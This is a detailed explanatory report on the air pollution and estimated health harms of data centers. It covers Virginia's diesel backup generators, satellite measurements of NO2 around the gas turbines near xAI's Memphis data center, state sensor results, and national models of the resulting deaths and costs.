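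The Washington Post commissioned researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University and the University of Washington to compare health effects instead of tons of pollution. They used permits and company filings through the end of 2024 for 132 data centers in Northern Virginia. They found that running the data centers' generators for less than an hour a week, on average, does as much harm to public health as five gas plants the size of Possum Point.

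The same analysis estimated the harm at a minimum of three premature deaths a year, or about 0.6 for each of the five plants. That is a small risk in a region of several million people, but a surprisingly large one for machines that run less than 1% of the time. The risk is likely to grow, because the state approved 19 more data centers in the region after the period the analysis covered, each typically with dozens of generators.

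### Permits to run outside emergencies

Virginia allows diesel generators with Tier 4 engines, or Tier 2 engines with added pollution controls, to run for extended periods outside emergencies, until they reach the emission limits in their permits. Sierra Club's *Looser Rules, Dirtier Air* counts 1,937 such generators at the state's data centers and says DEQ approved them without inviting public comment.

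That is almost 20% of the fleet, says Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter in *Data center backup generators pose growing threat to air quality* (Hausman, 2026). Bennett describes the permits as something "we are now beginning to see", which suggests that the number has grown, but the group gives no earlier count, so how fast is unclear.

These permits could reduce or increase local air pollution, depending on how much operators use the engines. The engines are cleaner, and at EPA's removal rates for SCR, one would have to run for 100 to 400 hours to emit as much NOx as an uncontrolled engine emits in 20. Neighbors would be exposed to less pollution if operators kept using the cleaner engines only for tests and outages, but may be exposed to more if operators use them to get through months of tight electricity supply.

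After a power crunch in the summer of 2022, state regulators proposed letting data centers in Northern Virginia run backup generators more continuously for five months, while the transmission network was short of capacity. Homeowners' associations fought the plan, and the industry eventually asked the regulators to withdraw it.

Emissions also depend on what counts as an emergency. If a planned power outage counts, thousands of engines without pollution controls may run during it. Virginia DEQ now has a guidance document on unforeseeable events during planned outages. Since July 2026, the state has also expected new permit applications to include controls equivalent to Tier 4, but most existing engines don't have them.

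### The winter storm of January 2026

In late January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought days of severe cold to much of the United States. On January 26, the US Department of Energy issued an emergency order to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. The order let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to switch to their backup generators.

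The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* allowed PJM to use the generators only as a last resort, when it was about to cut off other customers or had already begun to. The order exempted generators at hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and similar facilities. If PJM called on any generators, it had to send the department a list of them within a day. The order was due to expire on January 31, but the department extended it to February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

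In a review of the storm, quoted in Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026), PJM wrote that it "did not need to implement the order", so no generators ran on its instructions. Some coverage nevertheless gave the impression that the department had told grid operators to use them.

Some generators may have run for other reasons, such as local power failures. Nobody knows how many did, or for how long, because operators in Virginia don't have to tell DEQ when they start their engines. A DEQ spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the agency had no information on how many ran during the storm. The operators' emissions filings should eventually include those hours, but combined with the rest of the year's.

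It is also unclear how much power the generators could have supplied. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said more than 35 GW of backup generation was available nationwide. Analysts at the research firm Capstone put it at 9 GW and called the orders "a political tactic", Utility Dive reports. Capstone's figure looks too low for total generator capacity, since permits in Loudoun County alone cover 13.6 GW. But the generators could supply less than their total capacity, because a data center can relieve the grid only by as much as it was drawing, and most sites have more generators than they need at any one time.

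PJM used the storm to work out a procedure for next time. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts seven more emergency orders covering backup generators in the summer of 2026. On July 2, as demand in PJM's region hit a record, PJM warned large customers in three zones, including the one that serves much of Northern Virginia, that they might have to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. PJM didn't end up ordering the switch, according to Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*.

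EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) describes diesel generators switching on at a Digital Realty site in Ashburn over the July 4 weekend, and says other large power users ran theirs too. PJM credited "demand response" with keeping consumption manageable. Customers in these programs are paid in advance to promise to use less grid power in an emergency, which they can do by starting a generator. Capstone noted in January that some backup generators already took part.

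If that is what happened in Ashburn, grid problems can expose neighbors to generator pollution even without emergency orders, and the orders may not be the main way this happens. The Congressional Research Service concluded in October 2026 that it is unclear how much backup generators have been used in grid emergencies.

### When many generators start at once

Annual totals say little about the worst hour of the year. Take a data center with 50 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, about the average size in Virginia. Suppose that each one runs for 12 hours a year in tests, one engine at a time, and that the whole site then loses power for three hours. At full load and 8 kg of NOx per MWh, EPA's average for older diesels with basic controls, the emissions would be:

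| | Engines running at once | NOx per hour | Total NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of tests | 1 | 20 kg | 12 metric tons |
| One three-hour outage | 50 | 1,000 kg | 3 metric tons |

The outage increases the year's emissions by only a quarter, but while it lasts the site emits NOx at 50 times the usual rate. Modern engines at part load would emit less in both cases, so the ratio wouldn't change much. The concentration at a given house wouldn't rise exactly 50-fold, because the engines are in different places and the wind may carry the exhaust elsewhere.

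Short peaks matter most for NO2. It can cause breathing problems after exposures of 30 minutes to 24 hours, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Diesel pollution from data centers*. If an outage raised NO2 outside someone's home by 200 µg/m³ for three hours, the annual average there would rise by less than 0.1 µg/m³. The annual total is a better guide for estimates of deaths, which depend mainly on long-term exposure to PM2.5.

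A failure at one data center starts the backup generators at that site, while a substation fire can start them at several sites and a regional blackout would start them at nearly all. JLARC was otherwise reassuring, but it described a worst case in which a widespread outage starts hundreds of generators in a small area and pollutes the region's air.

Operators can schedule tests for times when the air is clean, but emergencies can happen when it is already polluted. Heat waves strain the grid on hot, sunny days, when heat and sunlight help turn NOx into ozone. When Vantage's generators ran through the night in Sterling in July 2026, smoke from Canadian wildfires had already made the air dangerous. A neighbor, Greg Pirio, left home to stay with family and told a local television station that the fumes were "hurting my lungs".

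Quincy, a small city in Washington State with a large cluster of data centers, has had a more thorough review of its diesel pollution. In 2012 a state appeals board ordered Microsoft and other data center companies to assess the health risks from all diesel sources in the city, including where exposure was highest and which sources were responsible. The companies submitted their final assessment in 2018. The Department of Ecology found technical problems that made the results inaccurate and published its own follow-up in 2020, which also covered NO2.

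The review took eight years, but it covered the combined exhaust of the whole cluster and other diesel sources. Virginia lawmakers considered a bill to study whether data centers cause air pollution that current oversight misses, but put it off until 2027. However, DEQ has begun a project to monitor the air in Loudoun and Prince William counties.

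## What has been measured in the air around data centers?

Most of what researchers know about Northern Virginia's generators comes from permits and company filings, which cover what the generators emit. Few people have measured the effect on the surrounding air. The most thorough study, published by Qiang and colleagues in November 2026, covers a different kind of site, the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. It analyzes satellite data from before and after the turbines arrived.

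### Measuring a gas from space

NO2 absorbs some wavelengths of sunlight more than others. An instrument on a satellite records the light coming back from the Earth, and software works out how much NO2 that light passed through. The result is a "column", the number of NO2 molecules in the lower atmosphere above each square centimetre of ground.

The researchers relied mainly on TEMPO, an instrument that stays above the same point on the equator and scans North America every hour during daylight. Each pixel covers about 2.1 by 4.4 km, according to *Capability demonstration of a JEDI-based system for TEMPO assimilation* (2025). They checked the results against TROPOMI, which passes over once a day in the early afternoon. TROPOMI has larger pixels than TEMPO but a longer record.

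Memphis had plenty of NO2 before the turbines came, from traffic, an airport, a refinery and power stations, and the amount changes with the weather and the season. The researchers isolated what was new in four steps:

1. They averaged the NO2 column within 5 km of the turbines.
2. They subtracted the average over a reference area 10 to 20 km away. They weighted the 201 usable grid cells in that ring so that, taken together, the cells resembled the area around the turbines in traffic, roads, vegetation, distance from the airport and refinery, and earlier NO2. They call the difference the "near-field excess".
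3. They matched each scan from 2026 with scans from the same calendar date and hour in 2024 and 2025. They used only scans between noon and 4 p.m., and only ground with usable data in all three years.
4. They averaged the excess over all the days in each year and calculated the change:

change = excess in 2026 − (excess in 2024 + excess in 2025) / 2

Step 2 removes anything that affects the whole city, such as a week of stagnant air. Step 3 removes the effects of season and time of day.

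From April to July 2026, the change in the NO2 column around the turbines was 1.10 units, where one unit is 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. This was an increase of about 49% over the average of 2.24 units in the two earlier years. The 95% confidence interval is 0.58 to 1.66 units, or 26% to 74%. The estimate uses 310 matched scans from 113 days.

In August and September the change grew to 2.69 units. The fleet was larger by then, and the winds were weaker, which accounts for about a third of the difference between the two periods.

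Analysts can often get the answer they want by choosing the right settings, so the team tried 300 combinations of season, reference area, time window and other settings. All 300 showed an increase. TROPOMI data also showed an increase. The near-field excess at the site stayed between 0.05 and 0.21 units every spring and early summer from 2019 to 2025, then rose by 0.79 units in 2026.

### How unusual the increase was

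The team then used TROPOMI to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States, chosen without looking at what happened there in 2026. Because some places vary a lot from year to year, it divided each location's change by a measure of its usual variation plus the uncertainty in the 2026 figure. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere in the six previous years was 2.68, near Green Bay, Wisconsin, in 2021.

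The median change at the other locations was 0.01 units, which makes it very unlikely that nationwide weather or an update to the satellite software caused the increase.

This ranking measures change, and Southaven isn't the most polluted place in the country. It came ninth when the team ranked places by their 2026 NO2 levels compared with their surroundings.

The researchers also searched the whole contiguous United States for lasting increases, without giving the software any locations to check. Southaven ranked first or second under all 52 combinations of settings that produced a ranking. Whenever it ranked second, a wildfire in Colorado ranked first.

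### Did the turbines cause it?

A large increase near the turbines could still have another cause. Four patterns point to the turbines.

NO2 rose as the turbine fleet grew. The increase stayed small through March 2026, while the fleet was below 0.7 GW. The fleet then reached 1.0 GW in April and 1.5 GW in May. Compared with the same month of 2024, NO2 was 0.61 units higher in April and 1.07 to 1.49 units higher in May through July. Over 14 months, each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR was associated with an increase of 0.16 units. Leaving out August and September 2026 halves that figure, so the link with capacity is more certain than its size.

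The extra NO2 was also downwind of the turbines. The researchers rotated every scan around the turbines so that the wind always blew the same way, and found that the gap between downwind and upwind NO2 had grown by 1.46 units. A change in the prevailing wind could have widened the gap by blowing Memphis's existing pollution over the site. To test this, they rotated the scans from all three years using the winds of a single year. The gap grew by 1.51 units with the 2026 winds, but by only 0.06 with the 2024 winds and 0.25 with the 2025 winds. The new NO2 followed the 2026 winds, as exhaust from a new source would.

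Exhaust builds up around its source when the wind is too weak to carry it away. Before the turbines arrived, the excess was unrelated to wind speed. In 2026 it was higher in weak winds, and winds below 3 metres per second accounted for about three-quarters of the increase but only 37% of the observations. The increase also fell by half about 3.9 km from the turbines.

Other nearby sources seem unlikely to explain the increase. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, runs a gas plant 1.5 km from the turbines and another 14 km away. Both report hourly emissions to EPA. Together they emitted about 11 metric tons more NOx from April to June 2026 than their average for the same months of the two previous years. That is 5 kg an hour, compared with an estimated 216 kg an hour from the turbines. When the team simulated the plumes of both plants, the plants contributed close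 to nothing to the increase.

Diesel construction equipment could also be responsible, but the satellite data show no increase from May to July 2025, when builders were already at work on the site and the first turbines had not yet arrived. The data also show no increase at a large data center under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

The method also showed no clear increase in Abilene, Texas, at a data center whose permit application lists ten turbines, all with SCR. The estimate was 0.19 units, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This is the expected result if SCR works, but the method could reliably detect only a change of about 0.4 units or more, so it could have missed a smaller increase.

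Taken together, I find it hard to think of another source that would fit all of this.

Most of the turbines without SCR have to be removed between March and July 2027, which will provide a further test. If they are the cause, NO2 should then fall well below its 2026 level.

### Who lives in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues define the hotspot as the area where the column rose by at least 0.5 units between April and September 2026. About 116,000 people live there, including 30,000 children and 18,000 people aged 65 or over. The total is 156,000 with a threshold of 0.25 units and 81,000 with a threshold of 1.0.

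The turbines stand in Mississippi, 1.6 km south of the Tennessee border. Mississippi let them run without an ordinary air permit, but 65.5% of the hotspot's residents live in Tennessee.

| | Residents | Black, non-Hispanic | Below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hotspot | 116,000 | 76% | 27% |
| Tennessee side | 76,000 | 93% | 31% |
| Mississippi side | 40,000 | 45% | 19% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | | 52% | 18% |
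| DeSoto County, Mississippi | | 33% | 10% |

Across the wider area, neighborhoods with more Black or poor residents had larger increases. This pattern disappears once the researchers account for each neighborhood's distance and direction from the turbines. The disparity therefore comes from the turbines' location next to the mostly Black neighborhoods of southern Memphis.

No official NO2 monitor is inside the hotspot. The two nearest are 25 km away in Tennessee and 28 km away in Arkansas, and EPA's records through May contain no 2026 data from the Tennessee monitor. Even a working monitor there would probably have missed the plume, because the satellite data show no increase in NO2 over either site.

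### Why a column isn't what people breathe

An NO2 column includes molecules several kilometres up, but people breathe only the bottom two metres of air. The same column can mean a high concentration at ground level if the NO2 stays in a shallow layer, or a low one if it mixes upward.

On an average afternoon from April to July, the air over Southaven mixed to a height of about 1,300 metres. If the extra 1.10 units of NO2 spread evenly through that layer, they would add roughly 0.3 parts per billion (ppb) at ground level. The US limit is 53 ppb for the annual average, so a 49% increase in the column may mean only a small increase in the NO2 people breathe.

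The true figure could be quite different, and a monitor on the ground would resolve the uncertainty. An average over a circle 10 km wide doesn't show the higher concentrations close to the turbines. TEMPO has no data at night, when the air often mixes through a much shallower layer. The software also uses a typical vertical profile of NO2 that doesn't include the new turbines' emissions, which tends to make the measured increase too small. But the exhaust is hot and rises, so some of it may pass over the nearest homes.

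### Estimating the emissions

The increase in NO2 is a measurement. The tons of NOx, the particles that form from it and the resulting deaths are all calculations.

For the emissions, Qiang and colleagues went through the 68 turbines one by one and multiplied capacity, load, hours of operation, fuel use and the NOx that each model emits per unit of fuel. The most common type burns 8.35 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per MWh and emits 0.094 pounds of NOx per MMBtu:

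8.35 × 0.094 = 0.785 pounds, or 0.36 kg of NOx per MWh

Some other models without SCR come out at 0.66 kg.

The hours come from a table for June 2026 that the operator's consultant gave Mississippi regulators. The researchers extended it to April, May and July. The total for the four months is 631 metric tons, which averages 216 kg an hour over all 2,928 hours in the period, or about 1,900 metric tons a year. That is about five times the annual limit for the turbines of the permanent power plant xAI is building on the same site.

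The team assumed a load of 80% of capacity. Loads of 60% to 100% give 162 to 269 kg an hour. As a check, they calculated the rate from the gas that a pipeline company scheduled for delivery to the site from mid-July to September, and got 181 to 309 kg an hour.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), a separate satellite study, points to a higher figure. It also used TEMPO, but estimated emissions directly from the plume and calibrated the method on US power plants that have exhaust monitors. It estimates that turbines without SCR emit 0.93 ± 0.18 kg of NOx per MWh, twice the average of 0.46 kg in the inventory. If all the turbines without SCR emitted at that rate, the whole fleet would emit about 435 kg an hour.

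One of Qiang and colleagues' results also suggests that 216 kg may be too low. They calculated that the TVA plant 1.5 km away could have produced the observed increase only by emitting 65 times as much as it did. At the plant's average rate for April to June, that is roughly 1,300 kg an hour. If the plant would have had to emit that much, 216 kg from a neighboring source shouldn't be enough. The simulation may underestimate how much NO2 a given source adds, and the plant's midday emissions may differ from its average. Still, the inventory seems more likely to be too low than too high.

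### Estimating the deaths

To get from NOx to deaths, the team used InMAP, a simplified model of how pollution travels and reacts. It estimates how much nitrate forms in each part of the country. The researchers then applied the standard formula to people aged 30 and over, using a 6% increase in the death rate for every extra 10 µg/m³. The result is about 4.4 premature deaths a year. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

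| Calculation | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.4 |
| Turbines at 60% to 100% of capacity | 3.3 to 5.4 |
| InMAP, with all exhaust released near the ground | 5.4 |
| AP4, another model, with exhaust released near the ground | 6.0 |
| EASIUR, a third model | 1.5 |
| Main estimate with a newer study of US adults | 8.5 |
| Main estimate with the Medicare study, ages 65 and over | 3.4 |

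All of these figures, except those in the row that varies the load, use the same emissions inventory. If the fleet emits twice as much NOx as the inventory lists, the deaths roughly double too.

The nitrate estimates also leave out the particles that the turbines emit directly, the effects of NO2 itself (such as childhood asthma), and the ozone that forms from NOx. The total harm is therefore probably larger than estimated.

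Most of the estimated deaths are outside the hotspot. InMAP places only half of them within about 150 km of the turbines, and 82% outside Mississippi, because much of the nitrate forms far downwind. People in the hotspot get most of the extra NO2, but the estimate doesn't include the health effects of NO2.

### Two days of tests in Memphis

Measurements on the ground around xAI's first data center, Colossus 1, have been far less thorough. In June 2025 the City of Memphis hired two companies to test the air in Boxtown, Whitehaven and downtown. The companies took samples on June 13 and 16, and the city announced that they had found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants. The city called the results "only a snapshot in time" but also "definitive and reassuring", according to MLK50 (2025), a nonprofit newsroom in Memphis. xAI welcomed the findings in a statement to the Memphis Flyer.

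Krystal Pollitt, an epidemiologist at Yale, told MLK50 that the range of pollutants tested was "excellent" but the design was flawed. On both days, the wind would not have carried turbine exhaust to the monitor in Boxtown. The testers had also placed that monitor under a staircase at the side of a church, where the building could block the airflow. John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made the same point about the wind.

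This objection seems decisive. A monitor upwind of a power plant measures the air before the exhaust gets into it. Its readings are useful for comparison with downwind ones, but alone they show almost nothing about the plant. Two days of measurements would be too few even with the right wind, because the amount of exhaust at any one place changes with the weather and how hard the turbines are running.

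The Southern Environmental Law Center, which was preparing to sue xAI, also objected that the tests covered ten pollutants but not ozone (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions*). Ozone is a serious problem in Memphis, so leaving it out makes the results a poor guide to the city's air. The omission matters less for judging the turbines, because readings taken as close to them as Boxtown would have shown little of the ozone that xAI added.

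In July 2025 Memphis Community Against Pollution announced a $250,000 project that would avoid most of these problems. The group planned to run sensors around the clock for several months, record wind speed and direction, and place some sensors at Shelby Farms, in another part of the area, for comparison. A researcher on the project said the sensors were 80% to 90% as accurate as EPA's instruments. The county health department, which had not done any testing of its own, was planning a monitoring station in South Memphis with a $411,000 EPA grant.

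Satellite data provide only weak evidence that the turbines at Colossus 1 raised NO2 levels. Qiang and colleagues compared September to November 2024, when the turbines were running, with the same months of 2023. NO2 was 0.25 units higher in 2024, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.46. The researchers didn't attribute the increase to xAI because one of the TVA plants is 1.7 km away and the comparison doesn't separate its emissions from those of the turbines.

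### Sensors in Data Center Alley

Satellites are less useful for backup generators. Qiang and colleagues estimate that their method can detect an increase only if a source emits at least about 100 kg of NOx an hour for months. That is nearly 900 tons a year, several times what all of Amazon's generators in Northern Virginia probably emit. Measuring how diesel generators affect the air requires instruments on the ground.

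Virginia began installing air sensors near data centers in February 2026. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Monitoring Project* describes seven movable sensors, paid for by an EPA grant, that measure carbon monoxide, NO2 and PM2.5. They start in Loudoun County and later move to Prince William County. If they detect elevated pollution, DEQ will bring in a mobile station with more accurate instruments and then decide whether to add permanent monitors.

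Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) covers March 3 to August 7. These are the averages from the sensors:

| Site | Months of data in 2026 | NO2 (ppb) | PM2.5 (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulles Airport | March to August | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Broad Run High School | March to August | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| 1757 Golf Club | April to August | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Farmwell Station Middle School | April to August | 3.7 | 8.0 |
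| Belfort Park Drive | May to August | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| Sterling Middle School | June to August | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Newberry Condo Association | March to May | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Steuart Weller Elementary School | March to June | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Heritage Farm Museum | March to June | 2.5 | 4.2 |

NO2 was low at every site. The highest average was about a tenth of the annual limit of 53 ppb, and 98% of hourly readings at each site were below 20 ppb. The hourly limit is 100 ppb, though EPA applies it to each day's highest hour over three years. Carbon monoxide was also far below its limits.

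Two sites, Belfort Park Drive and Sterling, had average PM2.5 above the annual limit of 9 µg/m³, but this doesn't show that the data centers were the cause. Smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada covered the region in mid-July. Monitoring at these two sites started late, so a few days of smoke make up a larger share of their data. The three sites where monitoring ended before July missed the smoke and have some of the lowest averages. The limit also applies to a three-year average, so a few months above 9 µg/m³ don't violate it.

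DEQ considers Dulles and Broad Run High School good upwind sites, given the usual winds. If the data centers added a lot of NO2, the other sites should have higher levels than those two, and they mostly don't. However, the airport also emits NO2, and the sites ran for different months, so the comparison would miss a modest effect.

DEQ's sensors could also miss short peaks. DEQ tested two of them, one after the other, beside its official monitor at Broad Run High School. They agreed fairly well with the monitor on PM2.5. For NO2, one sensor's readings accounted for 49% of the variation in the monitor's hourly readings, and the other's for only 17%. DEQ suggests the sensors are less accurate when NO2 levels are low. Sensors this imprecise may be good enough for measuring an average over several months, but not for measuring pollution in the hour when a data center loses power and all its engines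 start.

Matching the readings to generator use would help, but the analysis doesn't do that. DEQ would have trouble doing it because operators don't have to report when they start their engines.

Virginia DEQ has also looked at a Vantage data center in Loudoun that runs on its own gas turbines. A study for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, had estimated the health effects, and DEQ responded in April 2026 that increases in air pollution there were unlikely. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that DEQ had "asked a compliance question" while its own study was about health. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle how much pollution the turbines add to the air. Better measurements downwind of the site could show that.

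### Diesel particles in Quincy

Diesel soot is harder to track than NO2 because an ordinary PM2.5 monitor can't tell it apart from dust, smoke or other particles. In Quincy, Washington, the state Department of Ecology therefore combined newly available monitoring data with estimates of what each source emits, and mapped diesel particles from the various sources around the city. It did this in 2020 as a follow-up to the companies' flawed risk assessment.

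The department's public summary doesn't give the measured concentrations, so readers can't compare Quincy's levels with Loudoun's. But its approach fills a gap in Virginia's monitoring, which measures total PM2.5 without separating the data centers' soot from that of other sources.

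## How many illnesses and deaths do models attribute to data centers, and who bears them?

Estimates of illness and death from data center pollution come from models, because monitors and satellites can detect a rise in pollution but not how many people it makes ill. Published estimates for US data centers range from about three deaths a year for a single gas plant to about 1,300 for the whole country. Much of that range comes from differences in what the analysts chose to count.

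### From tons of exhaust to deaths and dollars

An analyst starts with the tons of each pollutant that a source emits in a year. An air quality model then estimates where the wind carries the pollution, how much of it turns into PM2.5 or ozone on the way, and how much the concentration rises in each place. The analyst combines those increases with population data to estimate people's exposure. The formula that links PM2.5 to death rates converts exposure into deaths, and similar formulas estimate heart attacks, asthma symptoms and missed workdays. Finally, the analyst assigns a dollar value to each outcome and adds up the values.

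EPA's COBRA simplifies the air quality step with a table, called a source-receptor matrix, that lists how much a ton of pollution released in one place raises concentrations in each county. COBRA multiplies these values by the tons the user enters. This is quick, but COBRA is a screening model, and Han and colleagues warn that it can't replace more sophisticated models for regulatory decisions about a particular site. It also reports results by county, so it assigns the same increase in pollution to a house beside a generator and one on the far side of the county.

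A full chemical transport model, such as GEOS-Chem, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates step by step how wind moves pollutants between the boxes and how they react inside each one. This takes far more computing than a fixed table, but it captures effects that the table handles badly. For example, NOx can destroy ozone in winter and create it in summer, and more particles form where the air already contains a lot of ammonia. InMAP and AP4, the models behind most of the Southaven estimates, are a compromise that uses simplified chemistry to keep running times short.

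Permits usually rely on a different kind of model. AERMOD, the model EPA prefers for permitting, estimates concentrations close to a source but doesn't simulate the reactions that turn gases into PM2.5 (Cork and Dominici, 2026, *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*). This is one reason a plant can pass its permit review even when a health model attributes deaths to it.

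Deaths make up more than 90% of the dollar totals, so the totals depend heavily on the value assigned to each death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and estimate it from surveys and from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Analysts normally use the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

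The EPA developed many of these methods, but in January 2026 it stopped calculating how much its air pollution limits save in health costs. It now considers only the costs to industry, according to the Center for Health Journalism.

### The national estimates

Han and colleagues used COBRA to estimate that US data centers caused 433 deaths in 2023, 401 of them from grid power and 32 from backup generators. They project 705 to 1,262 deaths in 2028, depending on how fast electricity use grows. The high-growth scenario also includes about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. (A case is an episode, so one person can account for many.)

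In *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined GEOS-Chem, an atmospheric chemistry model, with a model of which power stations run to meet demand. They attributed 513 deaths from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone to the grid power that data centers used in 2023. News reports cite the total of 650 deaths as an estimate by MIT researchers.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applied AP4 to about 2,800 data centers operating in 2025. He estimated about $25 billion of damage a year, of which $20 billion is climate damage from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion comes from air pollution.

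| Estimate | Year | Sources of pollution | Deaths | Air pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | Grid power, backup generators | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| Han and colleagues, low growth | 2028 | Grid power, backup generators | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| Han and colleagues, high growth | 2028 | Grid power, backup generators | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Grid power | 650 | |
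| Muller | 2025 | Grid power | | $4.6 billion |

Muller's $25 billion is mostly climate damage in 2025, while Han's $20.9 billion is health damage in a high-growth scenario for 2028. People sometimes mistake them for estimates of the same thing. Muller's total falls to $9.9 billion if the cost assigned to a ton of carbon dioxide is $50 instead of about $190.

A fairer comparison is air pollution damage per unit of grid electricity, which works out to about $35 per MWh from Han's figure for 2023 and about $18 from Muller's for 2025. Han's figure is higher partly because COBRA includes ozone and illness, while Muller counts only deaths from PM2.5. Han's total also comes to about $15 million per death, with illness included, while Muller values each death at $10 million before adjusting for inflation.

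The emissions data differ too. Muller used power stations' NOx and sulfur dioxide emissions from 2025, but Han used COBRA, whose baseline reflects the regulations in force in May 2018. If power stations have become cleaner than in that baseline, Han's estimates are too high.

If each death is valued at $10 million, Muller's estimate of $4.6 billion in air pollution damage would equal about 460 deaths, or fewer after the inflation adjustment. That is close to Han's number, though the data centers in Muller's study used about 40% more electricity. Muller's damage estimate rises to about $10.7 billion under a health formula in which deaths increase faster with pollution.

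The gap between Han's 401 deaths from grid power in 2023 and Chen's 650 probably has a lot to do with how they linked data centers to power stations. Han and Muller used averages, assigning 10% of a region's power station emissions to data centers that consume 10% of its electricity. Chen and colleagues modelled how the grid responds to the extra demand.

Suppose that half of a region's electricity comes from nuclear plants and wind farms, which would run anyway, and half from coal and gas. The extra electricity for data centers would then come entirely from coal and gas, so data centers would cause about twice as much pollution as the average method attributes to them.

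Chen's approach is better for estimating how many deaths data centers caused in a particular year. It is less useful for the long run, because utilities respond to lasting demand by building new plants or keeping old ones open.

The published ranges probably understate the uncertainty. Chen's 95% interval for deaths from PM2.5 is 469 to 557, which is much narrower than the difference between the studies' estimates. Han's range for 2023, from 320 to 546, mainly reflects the choice between two studies of PM2.5 and death rates.

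The figure of 1,300 deaths also depends on a forecast that has since changed. Han's high-growth scenario assumes that data centers will use 580 TWh in 2028. A newer projection by Smith and colleagues, at the laboratory that made the original forecast, implies roughly 430 TWh in 2028 if growth is steady. At Han's rate of about 2.2 deaths per TWh, that much electricity use would lead to about 930 deaths.

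For comparison, outdoor air pollution from all sources killed about 94,000 Americans in 2019, according to a World Health Organization estimate that Han and colleagues cite. The deaths attributed to data centers equal less than 1% of that number.

### What the national figures leave out

These studies cover all data centers, including those that store email and stream video, and none isolates AI. Muller also includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the total damage. Muller roughly calculates that AI causes $3.7 billion of damage, mostly to the climate, based on an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data center energy. Fifteen percent of the air pollution damage is about $0.7 billion. AI's share of energy use has probably grown since that estimate was made.

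The national estimates also leave out gas turbines that power data centers directly. Han's on-site figure covers backup generators, and the other two studies cover only the grid. The omission was minor in 2023 but matters more each year.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that each gigawatt of turbines without SCR, operated like those at Southaven and in a similar location, causes about 3.4 deaths a year. If the 16.9 GW of gas-fired capacity under construction for data centers in August 2026 had the same effect per gigawatt, it would cause about 57 deaths a year, or 9% of Chen's estimate for the grid. Many of the new plants will be cleaner than those turbines, but the 3.4 deaths include only those from nitrate particles.

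### Estimates for Northern Virginia

| What the estimate covers | Who produced it | Emissions assumed | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's backup generators | Han and colleagues, university researchers | 10% of permitted | 13 to 19 |
| Virginia's backup generators | Sierra Club, an environmental group | All permitted emissions | Up to 177 |
| Vantage's gas plant and generators | Cork and Dominici, for the Piedmont Environmental Council | All permitted emissions | 3.4 to 6.5 |

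The two estimates for backup generators nearly match when scaled to the same emissions, though the published figures are far apart. COBRA's results are nearly proportional to emissions, so Han and colleagues would get 130 to 190 deaths at full permitted levels, a range that includes Sierra Club's estimate of 177. Because both analyses used COBRA and started from permits that allow about 13,000 tons of NOx a year, their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent check on the number of deaths.

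Han and colleagues assumed 10%, which is higher than recent emissions, to allow for generators running more often to support the grid. At the 4% to 7% that VCU researchers found, Han and colleagues' method gives about 5 to 13 deaths a year. The Washington Post's minimum of three deaths for Northern Virginia alone is consistent with that range. So deaths from Virginia's backup generators probably number in the single digits or low teens in an ordinary year.

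Asthma symptoms are far more common than deaths in these estimates. Han and colleagues attribute about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year to the generators in their 10% scenario, and estimate the total health cost at $220 million to $300 million.

### The Vantage gas plant

The Vantage VA2 data center in Sterling, Virginia, has a permit for eight simple-cycle gas turbines and 51 diesel generators. The Piedmont Environmental Council commissioned Cork and Dominici, of the consultancy EmPower Analytics Group, to estimate the effects if the site emitted as much pollution as its permit allows.

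COBRA estimated 3.4 to 6.5 deaths and $53 million to $99 million in damage a year. It also estimated about 15 new cases of asthma, 2,600 cases of asthma symptoms, 540 lost school days and two nonfatal heart attacks a year. Some reposts wrongly put the annual damage in the billions of dollars, possibly because they used the study's totals for 30 years of operation, $1.59 billion to $2.97 billion.

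Cork and Dominici mapped people's exposure with InMAP but estimated deaths with COBRA, so the InMAP exposures can be used as a rough check on COBRA's death estimate. In InMAP, the average increase for Fairfax County's 1.15 million residents is 0.026 µg/m³. The study's rule of thumb is 0.7 deaths per 100,000 people for every 0.1 µg/m³, which makes about 2 deaths a year in Fairfax. The county has 38% of the total exposure, so the whole region would have between 5 and 6 deaths a year, which is within COBRA's range.

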